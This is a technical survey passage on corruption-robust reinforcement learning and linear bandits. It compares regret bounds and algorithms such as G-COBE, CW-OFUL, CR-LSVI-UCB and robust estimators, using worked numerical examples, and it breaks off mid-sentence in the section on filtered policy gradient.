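Suppose the first step of each episode offers no choice and leads to state Common with probability 0.999 and to state Rare with probability 0.001. In both states, the right action gives a reward of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.5, so both gaps are 0.3. GapComplexity is 2 · 2/0.3 + 4 · 3/0.3, or about 53, and would be the same if the two states were equally likely. But the second-best policy is wrong only in Rare, so it loses an average of 0.001 · 0.3 = 0.0003 per episode. The inverse of this policy gap is about 3,333, which is more than √T for a million episodes.

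GapComplexity better describes how hard this problem is. A learner that keeps separate data on each state needs a few hundred visits to Rare to find the right action. Those visits take a long time to accumulate, but the mistakes are as infrequent as the visits. A learner that could only compare the total rewards of whole policies would need about 1/0.0003², or 11 million, episodes to tell the two best policies apart.

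The regret bound for SUPERVISED.C still uses the finer measure, GapComplexity. It is of order C · min(GapComplexity, √(SAT)) + SAC(C + S), up to powers of H and logarithms. The factor C arises for the same reason as in the worst-case bound. If the number of corrupted episodes is constant, the dependence on the gaps is as good as in the i.i.d. case.

### Estimating every policy in phases

Chen and colleagues removed the multiplication by treating each policy as an arm. Their algorithm, BARBAR-RL, adapts BARBAR, the bandit algorithm with which Gupta, Koren and Talwar had made the cost of corruption additive. It works in epochs whose length grows roughly fourfold, and it never eliminates a policy for good:

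1. At the end of an epoch, it estimates each policy's gap to the best one and groups the policies whose estimated gaps are close to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.
2. In the next epoch, it allots each group a number of episodes proportional to 1/gap², up to logarithms, and mixes the groups at random.
3. It estimates all policies again from the new data and regroups them.

Policies that look bad get few episodes, which keeps the regret low. They still get some, so a good policy that looked bad because of early corruption can recover. As the epochs get longer, a fixed amount of corruption distorts the averages less. If the adversary is weak, the random mixing spreads the corruption over the groups in proportion to their size.

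There are up to A^(HS) policies, so playing each one separately would take too many episodes. The subroutine ESTALL instead stores the observed outcomes of each state-action pair and reuses them to simulate policies. At each step of a simulation, it draws an unused outcome for the current pair, and the simulation fails if none is left. If a policy's simulations fail too often at some pair, ESTALL plays that policy in the real environment and adds the new outcomes to the store. Each addition roughly doubles the data on that pair, so each pair needs only a logarithmic number of additions. With this reuse, the number of episodes grows with the logarithm of the number of policies.

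The computation still grows with the number of policies itself, since ESTALL simulates each one. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, there are 5¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 8 · 10⁶⁹. The constants are also large. In the two-step example with 64 policies, the theorem's settings require at least 26 million real episodes to estimate all values to within 0.1 with δ = 0.01. Playing each policy separately would take about 121,000 episodes in total, by a standard concentration bound.

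Let C^P again be the total corruption of the transitions, and let C^rew be that of the rewards, which Chen and colleagues write as C^r. Ignoring S, A, H and logarithms, the regret of BARBAR-RL is at most of order

min(√T, 1/Δ) + (1 + C^P)(C^P + C^rew).

The product of C^P and C^P + C^rew in the regret bound comes from ESTALL's failures. If ESTALL cannot finish an epoch of N episodes, the adversary must have used at least about √N of transition corruption in that epoch. BARBAR-RL then discards the data and repeats the epoch, still choosing policies by the previous epoch's estimates. An adversary who has distorted those estimates without causing a failure can then force BARBAR-RL to repeat the next epoch many times. Each repetition can add up to C^P + C^rew to the ordinary regret, and there can be on the order of C^P repetitions. If only the rewards are corrupted, C^P is 0 and the bound is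 additive.

### Why comparing copies costs √T

COBE avoids both the product and the exponential computation, but its first guess at the corruption is about √T. Lowering that guess would not be enough to recover logarithmic regret. Wei and colleagues show that BASIC's regret bound contains √T even when its base algorithm's bound is logarithmic. They attribute this to a general limit on choosing among learning algorithms, which Pacchiano and colleagues proved in 2020.

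Large gaps between policies do not imply large gaps between copies of the algorithm. Suppose the best policy is worth 0.8 and every other policy at most 0.5. A misled copy might play the best policy except in every 300th episode, when it plays one worth 0.5. It then earns on average only 0.001 less per episode than a copy that always plays the best policy. Detecting this difference from total rewards takes about 1/0.001², or a million, episodes. Over T = 1,000,000 episodes, the misled copy loses about 1,000, or √T, in reward.

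### Testing one policy against all the others

G-COBE gets around this limit by ensuring that the two sides of the comparison never use the same policy. It uses BASIC only to find a candidate for the best policy, then compares the candidate with a learner that may use any other policy. If the candidate is the best policy, the learner falls short of it by at least Δ in every uncorrupted episode, however well it learns.

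The algorithm runs in rounds, and round k uses the guess that 1/Δ + C is at most of order 2^k. The first guess does not grow with √T.

**Finding a candidate.** BASIC runs for L episodes, where L is proportional to 4^k. If its test fails, G-COBE moves on to the next round. Otherwise the candidate is the policy that the copy with the smallest guess played most often. When 2^k is large enough, this is the best policy, which the copy played in a clear majority of its episodes. The copy's total regret is then of order 2^k, and each episode with a wrong policy adds about Δ to it, so the copy played wrong policies at most 3 · 2^k/Δ times, taking the constant b₂ as 1. It played at least 11 · 2^k/Δ episodes in total.

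The opponent is COBE run on a modified MDP that excludes the candidate policy. Before each episode, the opponent chooses one state in which it will not be allowed to take the candidate's action. It can take any action in the other states. Every policy other than the candidate differs from it in at least one state, so the modified MDP includes all of them. If the candidate is the best policy in the example with Common and Rare, the opponent does best to deviate in Rare, where it loses only 0.0003 per episode. This is why G-COBE's guarantee depends on the policy gap and not on the gaps at individual states.

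**The contest.** A procedure called TwoModelSelect plays the opponent with probability p and the candidate otherwise, and keeps an estimate Δ̂ of the candidate's lead. It starts with p = 1/2 and Δ̂ of order 1/√L. After every episode it compares the two sides' rewards, weighted by their probabilities:

- If the candidate's lead is clearly less than half of what Δ̂ implies, it divides Δ̂ by 1.25.
- If the lead is clearly more than three times what Δ̂ implies for a full epoch, it multiplies Δ̂ by 1.25.
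- If neither happens by the end of the epoch, it keeps Δ̂ and makes the next epoch more than twice as long.

It then chooses p so that the opponent runs for an expected b₄/(2Δ̂²) episodes in a full epoch, where b₄ is constant up to logarithmic factors. The following table shows this for b₄ = 100 when the estimate Δ̂ stays at the true lead of 0.1.

| Epoch | Length | Probability of the opponent | Opponent's episodes |
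|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1/2 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 30,000 | 1/6 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 70,000 | 1/14 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 150,000 | 1/30 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 310,000 | 1/62 | 5,000 |
| 6 | 630,000 | 1/126 | 5,000 |

In a million episodes, the opponent plays about 28,400 times. If each play adds 0.1 to the regret, the total is 2,840, and doubling the number of episodes adds only about 500 more. The regret of the contest therefore grows as a power of log T.

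If the candidate is wrong, the opponent has access to the best policy, learns to use it and catches up. Δ̂ then falls below its starting value, TwoModelSelect stops, and G-COBE doubles its guess and begins the next round. Each such round adds at most about √L + C regret. Because √L doubles each round, the last round dominates the sum. With high probability, TwoModelSelect runs to the end once 2^k reaches the order of 1/Δ + C. If L would exceed T before that, G-COBE plays COBE for the remaining episodes.

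For tabular MDPs the resulting bound is, up to powers of H and logarithms,

min(S²A/Δ, √(S²AT)) + S²A + SA · C^a.

Wei and colleagues know of only one earlier method for choosing among learning algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than √T. Arora, Marinov and Mohri (2021) developed it for bandits without corruption, and it also separates the algorithms, in that only one of them has access to the best arm.

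### What G-COBE assumes

G-COBE's guarantee requires a single best policy. If two policies tie for best, Δ is 0 and only the √T bound is left. Ties are common and arise whenever the best policy never visits some state in which there is a choice. In the original two-step example, only the choice in Start at the first step matters, so 32 of the 64 policies are optimal. In the combination lock, all actions in the dead end are equivalent. The definitions of Lykouris and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues ignore ties by counting only nonzero gaps.

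The starting state must also be the same in every episode or come from a fixed distribution, and any departure from that distribution counts as corruption. COBE has no such requirement. The gap-dependent result holds only for C^a, because the root-mean-square measure reintroduces a term of order √T.

The constants in the proof are too large for the logarithmic regret guarantee to be useful in practice. The proof uses a b₄ of at least 1.5 million times ln(T/δ). For the two arms with averages 0.8 and 0.5, no corruption and δ = 0.01, BASIC must run for more than 500 billion rounds before the analysis guarantees that it has found the right candidate, though it may well do so much sooner.

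### Which bound is smallest

The next table compares the three bounds for a million episodes of the Common and Rare example, once with the original probabilities and once with both states equally likely. It leaves out H, S, A, constants and logarithms, replaces GapComplexity with 1/gap_min, and counts each corrupted episode as one unit of corruption, with only the transitions corrupted. It also leaves out the tie-breaking requirements just described so that the gap terms can be compared.

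| Algorithm | Probability of Rare | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPERVISED.C | either | 4 | 133 | 10,333 |
| BARBAR-RL | 0.5 | 9 | 117 | 10,107 |
| BARBAR-RL | 0.001 | 1,002 | 1,110 | 11,100 |
| G-COBE | 0.5 | 8 | 17 | 107 |
| G-COBE | 0.001 | 1,001 | 1,010 | 1,100 |

When both states are common, G-COBE has by far the smallest bound at 10 or 100 units of corruption. When one state is rare, SUPERVISED.C is better up to about 30 corrupted episodes, because it learns about each state separately. BARBAR-RL is never much better than both of the others here, and only its computation grows with the number of policies.

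A bound of min(GapComplexity, √T) + C would combine the advantages of SUPERVISED.C and G-COBE. Jin, Huang and Luo (2021) achieved this bound for unknown C in *The best of both worlds*, but only for corrupted rewards. Their algorithm is part of a line of work that seeks regret of order √T against fully adversarial rewards and of order log T when the rewards are i.i.d., without prior information about which case applies. It relies on importance-weighted estimates of the Q-function, which Lykouris and colleagues note do not easily extend to corrupted transitions. Wei and colleagues left open in 2021 whether the bound can be achieved when transitions are corrupted and C is unknown.

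## Linear function approximation

The tabular bounds all contain the number of states, so they are useless for a learner that rarely visits the same state twice. The usual remedy is to describe each state-action pair by d numbers, its features, and to assume that rewards and transitions are linear in them. Data on one pair then also inform the estimates for pairs the learner has never tried. But corrupted data affect those estimates too, and an extra bonus of order C/N is no longer enough.

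### Three linear models

In a linear bandit, every action a is a vector of d numbers, and its average reward is the inner product ⟨w\*, a⟩ with an unknown vector w\*. If w\* = (0.5, 0.3), the actions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) have average rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.48. A learner that has tried the first two actions often enough can predict the average reward of the third.

In a linear contextual bandit, the set of available actions changes from round to round, and regret compares the learner with the best action available in each round. An advertiser faces this problem when each visitor is different.

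A linear MDP has a known feature vector φ(s, a) for every pair, and unknown vectors θ\* and μ(s') such that

r(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ\*⟩ and p(s' | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s')⟩.

Both may differ between the steps of an episode. For any function V of the next state, it follows that

r(s, a) + Σ_{s'} p(s' | s, a) V(s') = ⟨φ(s, a), θ\* + Σ_{s'} μ(s') V(s')⟩.

Every Bellman update is therefore linear in the features, and the learner needs only d numbers per step to represent it, even with infinitely many states. A tabular MDP is the special case with d = SA, where each state-action pair has its own coordinate.

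Under corruption, a linear MDP resembles a contextual bandit more than a plain linear bandit. The feature vectors available to the learner depend on its current state, which an adversary can partly influence by corrupting transitions.

### Least squares with an elliptical confidence set

The standard algorithm for linear bandits, contextual or not, is OFUL, which Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári introduced in 2011. It estimates w\* by ridge regression, that is, by least squares with a small penalty λ on the length of the estimate:

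Λ = λI + Σ_i a_i a_iᵀ

ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σ_i a_i r_i

The matrix Λ records how much data the learner has in each direction. From it one computes the uncertainty of an action,

u(a) = √(aᵀ Λ⁻¹ a).

Suppose the learner has played (1, 0) 16 times and (0, 1) 4 times. If we leave out λ, the uncertainties of these actions are 0.25 and 0.5. The action (0.6, 0.6) has an uncertainty of 0.34, although the learner has never played it. In the tabular case, u is 1/√N.

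With high probability, w\* lies in the ellipsoid of all w with (w − ŵ)ᵀ Λ (w − ŵ) ≤ β², where the radius β is of order √d. The highest average reward of an action a over all w in this ellipsoid is ⟨ŵ, a⟩ + β·u(a). OFUL plays the action that maximizes this value, so β·u(a) is the bonus.

As with UCBVI, the regret of a round is at most twice the bonus. By the elliptical potential lemma, the sum of u(a_t)² over all rounds is at most of order d, up to a logarithm, because each play of an uncertain action makes its direction less uncertain. The sum of u(a_t) is then at most of order √(dT), and multiplying by β gives a regret of order d√T.

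LSVI-UCB, published by Jin, Yang, Wang and Jordan in 2020, carries this over to linear MDPs. Before each episode it works backwards from the last step:

1. For every past episode, it adds the reward observed at step h to the current upper bound V̄_{h+1} of the state that followed.
2. It fits a ridge regression of these sums on the features φ(s, a).
3. The upper bound for a pair is the fitted value plus β·u(φ(s, a)), capped at the largest possible value.

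The sums in the first step contain V̄_{h+1}, which the algorithm computed from the same data. The confidence bound must therefore hold for every function V̄_{h+1} could be, which raises β from order √d to order d. If rewards are divided by H, so that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, the regret is of order H√(d³T).

### How far corruption moves the estimate

If the adversary changes the reward of round i by c_i, the prediction for an action a moves by aᵀ Λ⁻¹ Σ_i a_i c_i. One can bound this in two ways. The first treats each corrupted round separately and gives

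u(a) · Σ_i |c_i| · u(a_i) ≤ u(a) · C/√λ,

where C is the sum of the |c_i|. It suffices to increase the radius β by about C, but this adds a regret of order C√(dT), since the radius multiplies the sum of all uncertainties. *Stochastic* noise has the same multiplier, but its radius does not grow with C. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) still has such a product of C and √T, in an algorithm that also groups and weights its data.

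The second bound applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to all the corrupted rounds together, which gives a shift of at most u(a) · √(Σ_i c_i²). The radius therefore only has to grow by √(Σ_i c_i²). With 100 fully corrupted rounds, it grows by 10 instead of 100. The larger radius adds √(dT) · √(Σ_i c_i²) to the regret, or √d times the root-mean-square measure C^r, which is why C^r appears in linear problems.

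Neither bound was needed in the tabular case, where each further visit to a state-action pair reduces the effect of a corrupted visit to it. In a linear problem, a corrupted action can have an unusually long feature vector, and its influence may then persist while the learner plays many actions with shorter vectors.

Lykouris and colleagues extended SUPERVISED.C to linear MDPs. Only the estimates and bonuses change, and each layer still combines a global and a subsampled estimate. For a known corruption budget θ, their robust version of LSVI-UCB, which also uses a technique from robust statistics, has regret of order √(dT) · (d + θ), up to powers of H. Because the budget is added to the confidence radius, it is multiplied by √T in the regret.

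For unknown C, the regret of SUPERVISED.C is of order

C · √((d³ + dA)T) + C² · √(dT),

up to logarithms and a factor of H^{4.5} in the first term and H^{5.5} in the second. As in the tabular bound, one factor C in the last term comes from the enlarged bonus and the other from the schedule. The bound can be below T only if C is below about T^{1/4}, or 32 for a million episodes. With d = 10, and ignoring A, H and the logarithms, it exceeds a million from 14 corrupted episodes onwards.

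### A hundred rounds that outweigh a million

Wei and colleagues use a one-dimensional contextual bandit to answer whether a more careful choice of the radius could remove the product. The true parameter is w\* = 1, and there is no noise. In the first C rounds, the learner chooses between the actions −1 and 1, and the adversary generates the rewards with the parameter −1 instead. In all later rounds, the rewards are clean, but the learner can only choose between −ε and ε.

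With T = 10⁶ and C = 100 corrupted rounds, ε = √(C/T) = 0.01. The estimate ŵ is an average that weights each round by the square of its action, so each corrupted round has weight 1 and each clean round has weight 0.0001. One corrupted round therefore cancels 10,000 clean ones. After half a million clean rounds, the estimate is still about −0.33.

Widening the confidence set does not help, whatever the radius. The actions −0.01 and 0.01 have the same uncertainty and receive the same bonus, so the learner chooses between them by the sign of ŵ alone. ŵ stays negative until the clean rounds outweigh the corrupted ones, which takes a million rounds. The learner loses 2 in each corrupted round and 0.02 in each clean one, for a total of about 20,200, whereas √T + C is 1,100.

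This value of ε is the worst possible for the learner, given T and C. With ε = 0.1, each mistake adds ten times as much regret, but the learner recovers after 10,000 clean rounds, and its regret over those rounds is only about 2,000. With ε = 0.001, it never recovers, but each mistake adds so little regret that the total is again about 2,000. In general, the adversary can force regret of order √(CT) on any version of OFUL that differs only in the size of its confidence set, even if the learner knows C.

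The corruption here is concentrated in a few rounds, so C^r is also of order √(CT). The C^r bound therefore cannot be improved for OFUL with an enlarged radius, except in its dependence on d, and a better bound requires a different estimator.

### Fixed action sets

The example depends on the action set changing after the corrupted rounds. If the actions are always the same, the learner can decide in advance how to spread its plays so that no single observation has much influence. Phased elimination does this. In the version of Liu and colleagues, each phase has m rounds, and m doubles from one phase to the next:

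1. The learner computes a G-optimal design for the remaining actions, a probability distribution p for which aᵀG⁻¹a is at most d for every remaining action a. Here G is the average of bbᵀ when b is drawn from p.
2. It draws its action from p independently in each round.
3. At the end of the phase, it estimates w\* from that phase alone, by (mG)⁻¹ Σ_t a_t r_t.
4. It drops every action whose estimated reward is below the best by more than 8√(d·ln(KT/δ)/m) + 2Z/m, where K is the number of actions and Z allows for the corruption.

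Corruption of size c in round t shifts the estimate for a by aᵀG⁻¹a_t · c/m. The choice of p keeps this shift to at most dc/m, so Z = dC is enough, even against a strong adversary. A weak adversary must choose the corruption before the learner draws a_t. The average size of aᵀG⁻¹a_t over that draw is at most √d, so Z = √d · C_∞ is enough, where C_∞ is the sum over rounds of the largest corruption planned for any action. With d = 10 and a phase of 10,000 rounds, one unit of corruption shifts an estimate by at most 0.001 under a strong adversary and by at most about 0.0003 on average under a weak one.

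The regret of a phase is about m times the threshold for dropping actions, which makes √(dm) + Z up to logarithms. Adding up the phases and replacing the number of actions with a suitable finite approximation gives

d√T + min{dC, √d · C_∞}.

The learner must know the relevant corruption level to set Z. Earlier phased algorithms fixed how often to play each action in a phase, and an adversary could predict the order. Drawing every action at random saves the factor √d against a weak adversary.

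If the learner does not know the corruption level, it can run phased elimination inside COBE, which compares copies of an algorithm that use different guesses of that level. According to Wei and colleagues, the regret is then of order √T + C^a, ignoring d, and G-COBE replaces √T with 1/Δ when 1/Δ is smaller.

Liu and colleagues also let the reward vector change adversarially in every round. Corruption still makes a difference in this setting because it can be any function of the action, while the changes in the reward vector are linear in the action. They achieve regret of d√T + √d · C_∞ against a weak adversary and √(d³T) + dC against a strong one.

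The difference in the first term comes from importance weighting, which multiplies the reward of an action played with probability 0.01 by 100. A strong adversary can wait until the learner draws such an action, so that one unit of corruption is also multiplied by 100. The October 2026 paper *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* replaces the importance-weighted estimates with ones whose sensitivity depends on a radius assigned to each action instead of on the inverse probability. This reduces the regret to d√T + dC. For a general action set, however, the algorithm needs a grid whose size grows exponentially with d, and no efficient algorithm with the same regret is known yet.

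A learner in a contextual bandit cannot use any of these designs, because an action it plans to play may not be offered again. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* gives this reason for abandoning elimination.

### Weighting samples by their uncertainty

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, found a simple way to limit the influence of individual rounds without controlling which actions are available. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL (confidence-weighted OFUL), gives round t the weight

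ω_t = min{ 1, α/u(a_t) }

and otherwise works like OFUL:

Λ = λI + Σ_i ω_i a_i a_iᵀ

ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σ_i ω_i a_i r_i

The more uncertain an action is when the learner plays it, the less weight its reward gets in the estimate. Optimism sends the learner to uncertain actions in order to learn about them, but their rewards get less weight because an observation in a direction with little data can distort the estimate most, and the learner has little to check it against.

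The weights limit how far corruption can shift the predictions. A corrupted round i shifts the prediction for a by at most |c_i| · ω_i · u(a_i), measured in units of u(a). The uncertainty of a_i can only fall as data accumulate, so ω_i · u(a_i) never exceeds α, and the total shift is at most αC. Setting α = √d/C makes this bound √d, which is the same order as the radius OFUL uses even without corruption.

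The lower weights also slow down learning, and He and colleagues bound this cost by splitting the rounds into two groups. In the rounds with full weight, the uncertainties add up to at most order √(dT), as before. In the others, ω_t equals α/u(a_t), so

u(a_t) = ω_t · u(a_t)²/α.

By the elliptical potential lemma, the sum of ω_t · u(a_t)² is at most of order d, so these uncertainties add up to at most order d/α, or √d · C. Multiplying both sums by the radius √d gives a total regret of order

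d√T + dC.

This holds even against a strong adversary that also sees the noisy reward. If the smallest nonzero gap between actions is Δ, the same algorithm has regret of order d²/Δ + dC, so its regret stays logarithmic when gaps are large.

In the one-dimensional example, the adversary changes the reward by 2 in each of the 100 corrupted rounds, so C = 200 by He and colleagues' definition. With λ, the noise level and the bound on w\* all set to 1, their formula gives α = 2/C = 0.01. The first corrupted round has an uncertainty of 1 and a weight of 0.01. By the hundredth, the uncertainty has fallen to about 0.67 and the weight has risen to 0.015. The 100 rounds have a total weight of 1.25 instead of 100.

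The clean actions are short enough that their uncertainty is below α, so they keep their full weight. Each contributes 0.0001, so the estimate becomes positive after about 12,500 clean rounds. By then the learner has lost 200 in the corrupted rounds and 250 afterwards, about 450 in total instead of 20,200.

The following table shows what happens if the learner assumes a different amount of corruption. The true amount is always 200.

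| Assumed corruption | α | Combined weight of the corrupted rounds | Clean rounds until recovery | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 20,200 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 34.5 | 345,000 | 7,100 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 1.25 | 12,500 | 450 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 9,500 | 390 |

In the first row every weight is 1, so the algorithm is ordinary OFUL. In the last row the clean rounds lose most of their weight too, and the extra caution helps little. With noisy rewards this caution would increase regret, because the regret bound includes a term of d times the assumed corruption.

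If C is unknown, one can set the assumed corruption to √T. The regret is then of order d√T as long as C is at most √T, or 1,000 units of corruption in a million rounds. The guarantee no longer holds for larger C, and He et al. proved that this is essentially unavoidable against a strong adversary for algorithms with optimal regret on clean data. Against a weak adversary, COBE with CW-OFUL as its base algorithm has regret of order d√T + dC for every C, without needing to know C.

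### Weighted regression in linear MDPs

*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same weights to LSVI-UCB. The resulting algorithm, CR-LSVI-UCB, fits a weighted regression at every step of the backward pass and computes the weights separately for each step. A corrupted transition changes the observed next state and hence the value that enters the regression, so it affects the regression in the same way as a corrupted reward.

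Ye and colleagues measure corruption by the change in the Bellman update at the pair the learner actually visits, added up over the episodes for each step separately. Let C be an upper bound on these sums. With rewards scaled so that an episode pays at most 1, the regret for linear MDPs is of order

H√(d³T) + HdC.

The c_t of Wei and colleagues already contains the factor H that appears in the second term, so this factor does not make the result weaker than theirs. The rest of the bound is the same as that of LSVI-UCB on clean data. The proof follows the one for bandits. Optimism holds up to a total error of HC, the weights keep the radius at its usual order, and the weighted uncertainties again add up to the two terms of the bound.

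CR-LSVI-UCB is efficient for linear MDPs because its weighted ridge regression has a closed-form solution. It has an additive bound against a strong adversary but requires C as an input. COBE removes this requirement while keeping the algorithm efficient and the bound additive, but only against a weak adversary.

Wei and colleagues had proposed two other base algorithms for COBE. One is LSVI-UCB with a larger radius, which has regret of order √(d³T) + d·C^r up to powers of H. The other is VARLin, the first algorithm to achieve an additive bound in C^a for linear MDPs. It adapts a clipping technique that Zhang and colleagues had developed for a different purpose. In the bandit version, VOFUL, the learner keeps every parameter that passes every test in a large family, and each test limits how much a long action can count. In the one-dimensional example, clipping at 0.01 makes a corrupted round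 count 100 times as much as a clean one, rather than 10,000 times. Weighted regression achieves nearly the same ratio, about 125, with a single estimate.

VOFUL is computationally inefficient because it has to search a nonconvex set, which He and colleagues describe as the intersection of exponentially many sets. VARLin has the same drawback. According to Ye and colleagues, its regret with COBE is of order Hd^{4.5}√T + Hd⁴C.

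The next table compares the bounds for unknown C, for d = 10 and a million episodes. It leaves out A, H, constants, logarithms and the small terms that COBE adds, and counts each fully corrupted episode as one unit of corruption.

| Algorithm | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPERVISED.C | 34,800 | 632,000 | over 10⁶ | over 10⁶ |
| COBE with LSVI-UCB | 41,600 | 63,200 | 131,600 | over 10⁶ |
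| COBE with VARLin | over 10⁶ | over 10⁶ | over 10⁶ | over 10⁶ |
| COBE with CR-LSVI-UCB | 31,600 | 31,700 | 32,600 | 131,600 |

The first term of the VARLin bound alone is about 32 million and falls below T only after a billion episodes, so VARLin's optimal dependence on T and C is of little use at this size. The advantage of CR-LSVI-UCB over LSVI-UCB depends on how the corruption is spread. If every episode is corrupted by 0.0001, C^a and C^r are both 100, and both algorithms have a bound of 32,600.

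### General function classes

Practical reinforcement learning usually approximates values with a class F larger than the linear functions, such as the functions a neural network can represent. The theory then needs a substitute for the dimension d. A common choice is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013.

Two functions in F are ε-close on a set of points if the squares of their differences at those points sum to at most ε². A point z depends on earlier points at accuracy ε if any two functions that are ε-close on the earlier points also differ by at most ε at z. The eluder dimension at accuracy ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε, no point depends on its predecessors at accuracy ε′. It measures how often a learner that has fitted all earlier data can still predict badly at a new point.

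For functions of the form f(a) = wa, an action is independent of the earlier ones only if its square exceeds the sum of their squares. A sequence of actions between 0.01 and 1 in which each is independent of the earlier ones can therefore have at most 15 members. In the example of Wei and colleagues, the large actions come first, so the later, small ones count as already understood. This is how the adversary's early rounds can mislead OFUL for so long. For linear functions of d features, the eluder dimension is of order d up to logarithms, and for quadratic functions of order d².

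Ye and colleagues generalise the uncertainty of a point z to

u(z) = sup_f |f(z) − f̂(z)| / √(λ + Σ_i ω_i (f(z_i) − f̂(z_i))²),

where f̂ is the fitted function and f ranges over the functions still consistent with the data. A point is uncertain if some function nearly agrees with f̂ on all past data but not at z. For linear functions this is essentially the earlier u(a). The weights are again min{1, α/u}.

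Part of the linear proof fails for general function classes. In the linear case, multiplying an observation by a weight is equivalent to observing a shorter action, so the elliptical potential lemma still applies to weighted data. A general function class is not closed under this scaling. Ye and colleagues therefore group the samples by uncertainty so that the weights within each group are similar and roughly cancel.

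The other difficulty, in MDPs, is that the bonus now comes from an optimisation over all past data, and there can be so many possible bonus functions that a bound covering all of them is useless. For classes with a small eluder dimension, Ye and colleagues instead compute the uncertainty from a small, carefully sampled subset of the data.

With dim for the sum of the eluder dimensions over the H steps, and N for the number of functions needed to approximate the relevant classes, the regret is of order

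√(TH · dim · ln N) + dim · C

for known C, up to logarithms. The class F must also contain the result of every Bellman update in the nominal MDP. The algorithm is efficient if the weighted regression over F is, which one can't take for granted with neural networks.

Wei and colleagues had combined COBE with GOLF, an algorithm that Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi published in 2021. GOLF keeps all functions that nearly satisfy the Bellman updates on past data and follows the one with the highest value in the starting state. Finding this function is computationally intractable in general. GOLF's regret with COBE is of order √T + C^r, so a few heavily corrupted episodes can again add √(CT) to the regret. But GOLF works whenever the Bellman-eluder dimension is small, which covers more problems than a small eluder dimension does. Wei and colleagues left open whether an additive bound in C^a is possible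 for this larger class, and Ye and colleagues' result settles this only for the problems in it that have a small eluder dimension.

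## Replacing averages with robust estimators

Weighting samples by their uncertainty limits the influence of a corrupted observation, but the estimate is still a weighted average of all the data. Estimators from robust statistics change little when a small share of the observations is bad, however extreme those observations are. Another way to convert an algorithm is therefore to keep its structure and replace each sample average or least-squares fit with a robust estimator. The resulting guarantees usually depend on ε, the share of the data that is corrupted, rather than on the total corruption C.

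### Ten numbers, one of them wrong

In the Huber contamination model, each observation comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution with probability ε. The adversary chooses the arbitrary distribution, but which observations come from it is random. Under strong contamination, the adversary sees the whole data set and then changes any observations it likes, up to a fraction ε of them.

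Suppose a learner has observed these ten rewards for the same action, in this order:

0.8, 0.6, 1.0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.5, 1.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8

The ten rewards average 0.8. If an adversary changes the fifth reward from 0.9 to −100, the average falls to −9.29. A trimmed mean leaves out the smallest and largest values, here −100 and 1.1, and averages the other eight, which gives 0.75. Median-of-means splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. With five pairs, the averages are 0.7, 0.85, −49.75, 0.9 and 0.85, so the estimate is 0.85, the same as without the corruption.

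Both methods tolerate only a limited amount of corruption. A second value of −100 would remain after trimming and ruin the trimmed mean, so the learner needs an upper bound on the share of bad data. Median-of-means with five groups withstands two bad values but not three in different groups. Using more groups tolerates more corruption but makes each group smaller and its average noisier.

The true distribution must also satisfy some condition, because otherwise the learner can't distinguish a rare genuine value from a corrupted one. A finite variance is enough. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, use a trimmed mean that Lugosi and Mendelson published in 2021. It finds the cut-off values from one half of the data and averages the values between them in the other half. With M observations and standard deviation σ, its error is with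 probability at least 1 − δ at most of order

σ · (√ε + √(ln(8/δ)/M)),

provided that M is at least 2 ln(8/δ).

More data reduces the second term but not the first. For example, suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, while another gives 10 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise. The second has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1. An adversary who corrupts 1% of the first action's rewards can make the two look identical, so every estimator is off by at least 0.05, about half of σ√ε, for one of them. Stronger assumptions about the tails of the distribution would rule out such examples and allow a smaller error.

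If all rewards, including corrupted ones, lie between 0 and 1, corrupting a share ε of them moves the plain average by at most ε, so trimming helps little. Robust estimators are mainly useful when a corrupted reward can be arbitrarily large.

### Filtering the policy gradient

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, apply this idea to natural policy gradient, which improves a policy in small steps instead of computing upper bounds on values. They use discounted rewards, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the episode length H. They assume that every policy's Q-function is linear in d known features φ(s, a).

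The adversary is strong and also sees the true outcome of each step. In a fraction ε of the episodes, it can then replace the reward with any value, however large, and the next state with any state.

Each iteration of natural policy gradient has three steps:

1. The learner plays M episodes with its current policy. Each yields a state-action pair and the total reward that followed it up to a random stopping time, which is an unbiased estimate of that pair's Q-value.
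2. It fits a linear function ⟨w, φ(s, a)⟩ to these estimates by least squares.
3. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η⟨w, φ(s, a)⟩), where η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Filtered policy gradient (FPG) changes only the second step, where it uses SEVER, a robust regression method that Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced in 2019. SEVER starts with an ordinary fit and computes the gradient of each data point's squared error, which measures how strongly that point influences the fit. It finds the direction in which these gradients vary most and scores each point by its squared deviation in that direction. If the average score is above a threshold, SEVER removes points at random, with probability proportional to their scores, and fits again.

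The filter works because a small group of points can move the fit only if each has much more influence on it than a typical clean point. As long as the average score is too high, the corrupted points have at least half of the total score, so SEVER removes at least as many corrupted points as clean ones on average.

The guarantee follows from a bound on the loss of the average policy. Apart from a term that shrinks with the number of iterations, this loss is at most the average over iterations of

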